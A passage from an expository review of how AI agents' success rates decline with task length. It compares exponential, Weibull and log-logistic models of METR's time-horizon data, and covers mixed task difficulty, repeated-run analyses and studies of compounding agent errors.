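The choice of curve also affects estimates of what agents cost. *Agent Economics*, a forum post from early 2026, used Ord's exponential to estimate roughly whether agents are economically feasible. It concluded that the half-life is the only input that matters much. It also argued that longer half-lives require a breakthrough in continual learning (the ability to keep learning while working), which some people expect to take 5 to 20 years.

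The half-life (T50) strongly affects the cost of completing a task because failed attempts cost money too. If an agent succeeds with probability S, and the user can recognise success and starts again after each failure, the average number of attempts is 1/S. For a task ten times as long as T50, that average is 1,024 under the exponential, but 16 under the Weibull with k = 0.6 and 7 under the log-logistic with b = 0.8, which both have falling hazard rates. Doubling T50 cuts the exponential figure by 97%, to 32, but cuts the Weibull figure only to about 6, so the half-life matters much less when the hazard rate falls.

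Later progress has also undermined the forecast of a long wait. *Agent Economics* put the best agents' T50 at 2.5 to 5 hours, based on METR's 2025 data. By late 2026, according to Faisal, it was about a work week.

A revised version of the estimate uses a falling hazard rate. In this version, dividing a long plan among several agents is always worse than having one agent retry the whole plan, because each new agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. With k = 0.6, one agent has a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as T50, while four agents working in sequence, each doing a quarter, have a 6% chance.

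But this advantage disappears if someone can check each quarter before the next begins. At two attempts per quarter on average, the relay then takes eight T50s' worth of work, compared with about 20 for a single agent that retries from the start. The case against the relay also assumes that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, which METR's comparison of different tasks doesn't directly show.

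## Why success falls as tasks get longer

In Ord's explanation, success rates fall because longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. But longer tasks may also have harder steps, and tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. All three produce curves like METR's, so the curves can't show which one is responsible, or whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task.

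### The hardest step

Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, proposed that agents fail at long tasks because those tasks are more likely to contain one particularly hard step. Suppose a task gets n random numbers, one for the difficulty of each step, and the agent gets m random numbers from the same distribution to represent its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest number. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall, and m of them belong to the agent, so

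success = m / (m + n)

An agent with 60 numbers succeeds 50% of the time against a task with 60 numbers, 33% of the time against one with 120 and 11% of the time against one with 480. METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives almost these three success rates for tasks of one, two and eight hours, respectively.

If n is proportional to human time t, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + t/T50), where T50 is the task length at which n equals m. This is METR's log-logistic curve with the exponent b fixed at 1, which explains the match. With b fixed, the curve has only one adjustable number per agent, so Ord's exponential is no longer simpler.

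Hilton ran METR's code on the original data to test whether b was close to 1. Across 14 models, b ranged from 0.71 (GPT-2) to 1.13 (a version of GPT-3.5), with an average of 0.86. It was 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 0.56 for humans. Hilton suggested that most values were a little below 1 because human time is a noisy measure of n, and noise flattens the curve. Newer agents are further from the predicted value of 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the same kind of curve to TH1.1, and b works out at 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6.

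Hilton acknowledged that both models leave something out. Ord's ignores an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and Hilton's ignores the possibility of failing on a step that isn't the hardest. Ord replied that he saw the constant hazard rate as "something of a null hypothesis" and expected a better model to beat it eventually. He found it odd that Hilton's model compares only the two highest numbers, and thought it more natural for the agent to face the steps one by one, each with its own chance of success. Hilton thought that an ideal model would have both more steps and harder steps in longer tasks, but that METR's data was too noisy to estimate the extra parameters.

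Hilton's model is closely related to Ord's. In Hilton's model, the agent's highest number stays the same throughout an attempt, and each of the task's numbers has the same chance of exceeding it. For any given highest number, the chance of success therefore falls exponentially with n, as in Ord's model. Hilton's curve is the average of many exponentials that fall at different rates. A constant failure rate within each attempt can therefore produce an exact log-logistic curve, if the rate has the right distribution across attempts.

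### Tasks of the same length aren't equally hard

The hazard rate can also vary between tasks. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Ord noted that some tasks may be easier per minute of human time than others. Averaging over them would make the hazard rate seem to fall, even if it were constant within each task. He thought differences in ability between people might explain the human curve in the same way.

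Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 240 minutes on the other half:

| Task length | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Success overall | Two runs both succeed | Both succeed if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 58% | 53% |
| 60 minutes | 6% | 84% | 45% | 36% | 20% |
| 240 minutes | almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |

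If success fell along a single exponential, a 45% success rate at 60 minutes would imply about 4% at 240 minutes. It is 25% instead because by then the agent has failed nearly all the harder tasks but still often succeeds at the easier ones. Someone who saw only the overall column would conclude that the hazard rate falls from about 2.5% per minute at the start to 0.3% at 240 minutes, even though it is constant within each task.

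The last two columns show how to detect the mixture. If all 60-minute tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of the time. In the mixture, both succeed 36% of the time, because a first success makes it likely that the task is easy.

METR's data shows this kind of agreement between runs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task in that range had a 50% chance of success, the six runs METR now does per task would all agree on only about 3% of tasks, not two-thirds.

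Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole of TH1.1. When an AI attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. A curve based only on how long tasks take humans, with runs treated as independent, predicted about 60%. Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. Some of the extra agreement comes from tasks that suit one AI better than another, so difficulty depends partly on the AI.

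Mixed difficulty also changes how much retrying helps. With a 25% success rate on 240-minute tasks, an agent would seem to need four attempts on average to succeed. But in the example, the easier tasks take two attempts on average and the harder ones more than 65,000. After two failures in a row, the task has an 80% chance of being one of the harder ones, so a user should probably stop retrying.

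### How much difficulty varies

In February 2026, Jonas Moss estimated how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for AI, using a model that gives each task its own difficulty on top of the part explained by human time. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was more than 20.

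Moss argued that a spread this large undermines METR's 80% horizons. An 80% horizon can mean the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task. Both definitions give the same length at 50%, but at 80% the very hard tasks lower the second figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss got 21 minutes by the first definition and about 48 seconds by the second, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss thought that METR's figure was closer to the first, but that users need the second.

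METR staff replied that their method was closer to the second definition, because they fit the curve to every run at a given length, regardless of difficulty. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that the method matched either definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the second definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading agents were about twice as long as METR's.

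Moss and the statistician probably disagree because Moss's spread includes errors in the human times, many of which are estimates. The statistician based the horizons only on tasks with measured times. Moss agreed that the uncertainty in human times needed modelling and that, for now, the 80% horizons depended heavily on prior assumptions. The agreement between repeated runs is stronger evidence of mixed difficulty than the 4.7-fold figure, but it can't distinguish a hard task from a long task whose recorded time is wrong.

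### What repeated runs can reveal

Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard rate because Hamilton's Weibull curves had k below 1 for every agent. Zhao showed in November 2026 that a k below 1 doesn't establish that the hazard rate falls within a task. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard rate but difficulty varied between tasks, and the fitted k was 0.53, slightly below the typical value for real agents.

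Zhao's model assumes that each task has its own difficulty and that the hazard rate changes in the same way within every task. Mixing the tasks can only make the overall curve flatter than the curves within tasks. A fitted k of 0.6 therefore means that k within tasks is at least 0.6, but it could equally be 1 or 2. More data of the same kind would not narrow this down.

Repeated runs can narrow it down. If a task's difficulty is Z, the chance of success on it is e^(-Z × t^k), with t in suitable units. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of that, e^(-2Z × t^k). Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long would double the exponent in the same way. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for any mixture of tasks:

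chance that two runs succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

With a constant hazard rate, k is 1 and the factor is 2, so in the example above, two runs both succeed on 36% of 60-minute tasks and a single run succeeds on 36% of 120-minute tasks. The factor is 3.2 if k is 0.6, and 1.4 if k is 2. Zhao could therefore estimate k within tasks by measuring how far apart the two curves are.

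The table gives Zhao's results for leading models, those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes. It shows how many had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1, which would mean a rising hazard rate.

| Runs used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

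For GPT-5 in TH1.0, the best estimate of k was 3.7, which means that two successes in a row were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.2 times as long. No model in any of Zhao's analyses had an interval for k entirely below 1, which would be needed to show a falling hazard rate. Zhao treats this as a failure to find a falling rate, which is weaker than evidence against one.

The last row is the main reason for doubt. Across all the models in TH1.1, not just the leading ones, the median k was about 1.5 for all tasks, 1.3 for tasks with measured human times and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times, although the sets of models differed slightly. Since k was lower for each kind of task alone than for both together, combining them may exaggerate it. Zhao lists this as a possible explanation, along with errors in the human times, but couldn't confirm either.

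The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If a server problem makes several runs fail together, their results match for reasons unrelated to the task, and the estimate of k is too high. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with runs started at different times. The results of runs started together didn't match noticeably more often than those of other runs, but the check would usually have missed a modest correlation. The method further assumes that difficulty varies equally at every task length and that the success curve is log-logistic. The log-logistic assumption is reasonable for leading agents, because Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curves nearly coincided with the log-logistic for the strongest AIs.

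Reading k as a change during a task also assumes that a long task is like a shorter one continued, so that the first two hours of an eight-hour task are as risky as a whole two-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption. If eight-hour tasks were harder from the start, as they might be, success would fall faster with length and k would look higher, even if no agent became more likely to fail as it went on. If long tasks were more repetitive, k would look lower. Ord's reading of METR's curve as a survival curve depends on the same assumption. Zhao proposes testing it by giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs of each.

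### Errors step by step

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that could be made longer without becoming harder. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between -99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the information it needed and didn't have to plan anything. The researchers could also score each addition separately, even if the previous total was wrong.

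Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but by turn 15 the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had become so long. Adding more errors lowered accuracy further. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

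The results with a perfect history come closest to testing Ord's model, because a hazard rate is the chance of failing given no failure so far. They suggest a rising hazard rate for the smaller models and a nearly constant one for the larger ones. Earlier errors can't raise the hazard rate in this task, since a single wrong total already counts as failure. They could in real work, where a small mistake may not end the task but can make a fatal one more likely later.

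That effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. The leading agents in METR's data include reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5, so the effect of earlier mistakes probably doesn't explain why their k was above 1 in Zhao's analysis. However, running totals are much simpler than METR's tasks, and Sinha and colleagues gave no credit for correcting a mistake.

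Success on more realistic tasks doesn't consistently fall faster than an exponential. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, when a constant failure rate predicts 33%. It attributes the shortfall to errors that persist from step to step. But errors that cluster this way should have the opposite effect, because they leave more runs with no errors. Qwen3 30B also isn't typical, since the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the roughly 34% that a constant failure rate predicts.

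Agents' errors cluster in real work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used step-by-step labels for agents' work on software and computer-use tasks. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Differences in task difficulty could explain part of this gap, because agents make many errors on hard tasks whether or not one error leads to the next. Sinha and colleagues avoided that problem by deliberately inserting errors.

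The mistakes that cause failure also tend to come early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and identify the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. A constant hazard rate can produce a similar result, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the rate starts high and falls. If the rate were constant, half of all failed attempts at a task four times as long as T50 would go wrong in the first 23% of the task.

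In records of individual mistakes, Rahman and colleagues found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. The rate was much higher in software engineering, where failed tests and error messages often exposed mistakes that the agents had missed. Ord's suggestion that agents recover poorly fits many of these runs, but recovery depends heavily on the feedback an agent gets. About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake. The failure built up gradually, which doesn't fit a chain of steps that an agent either passes or fails.
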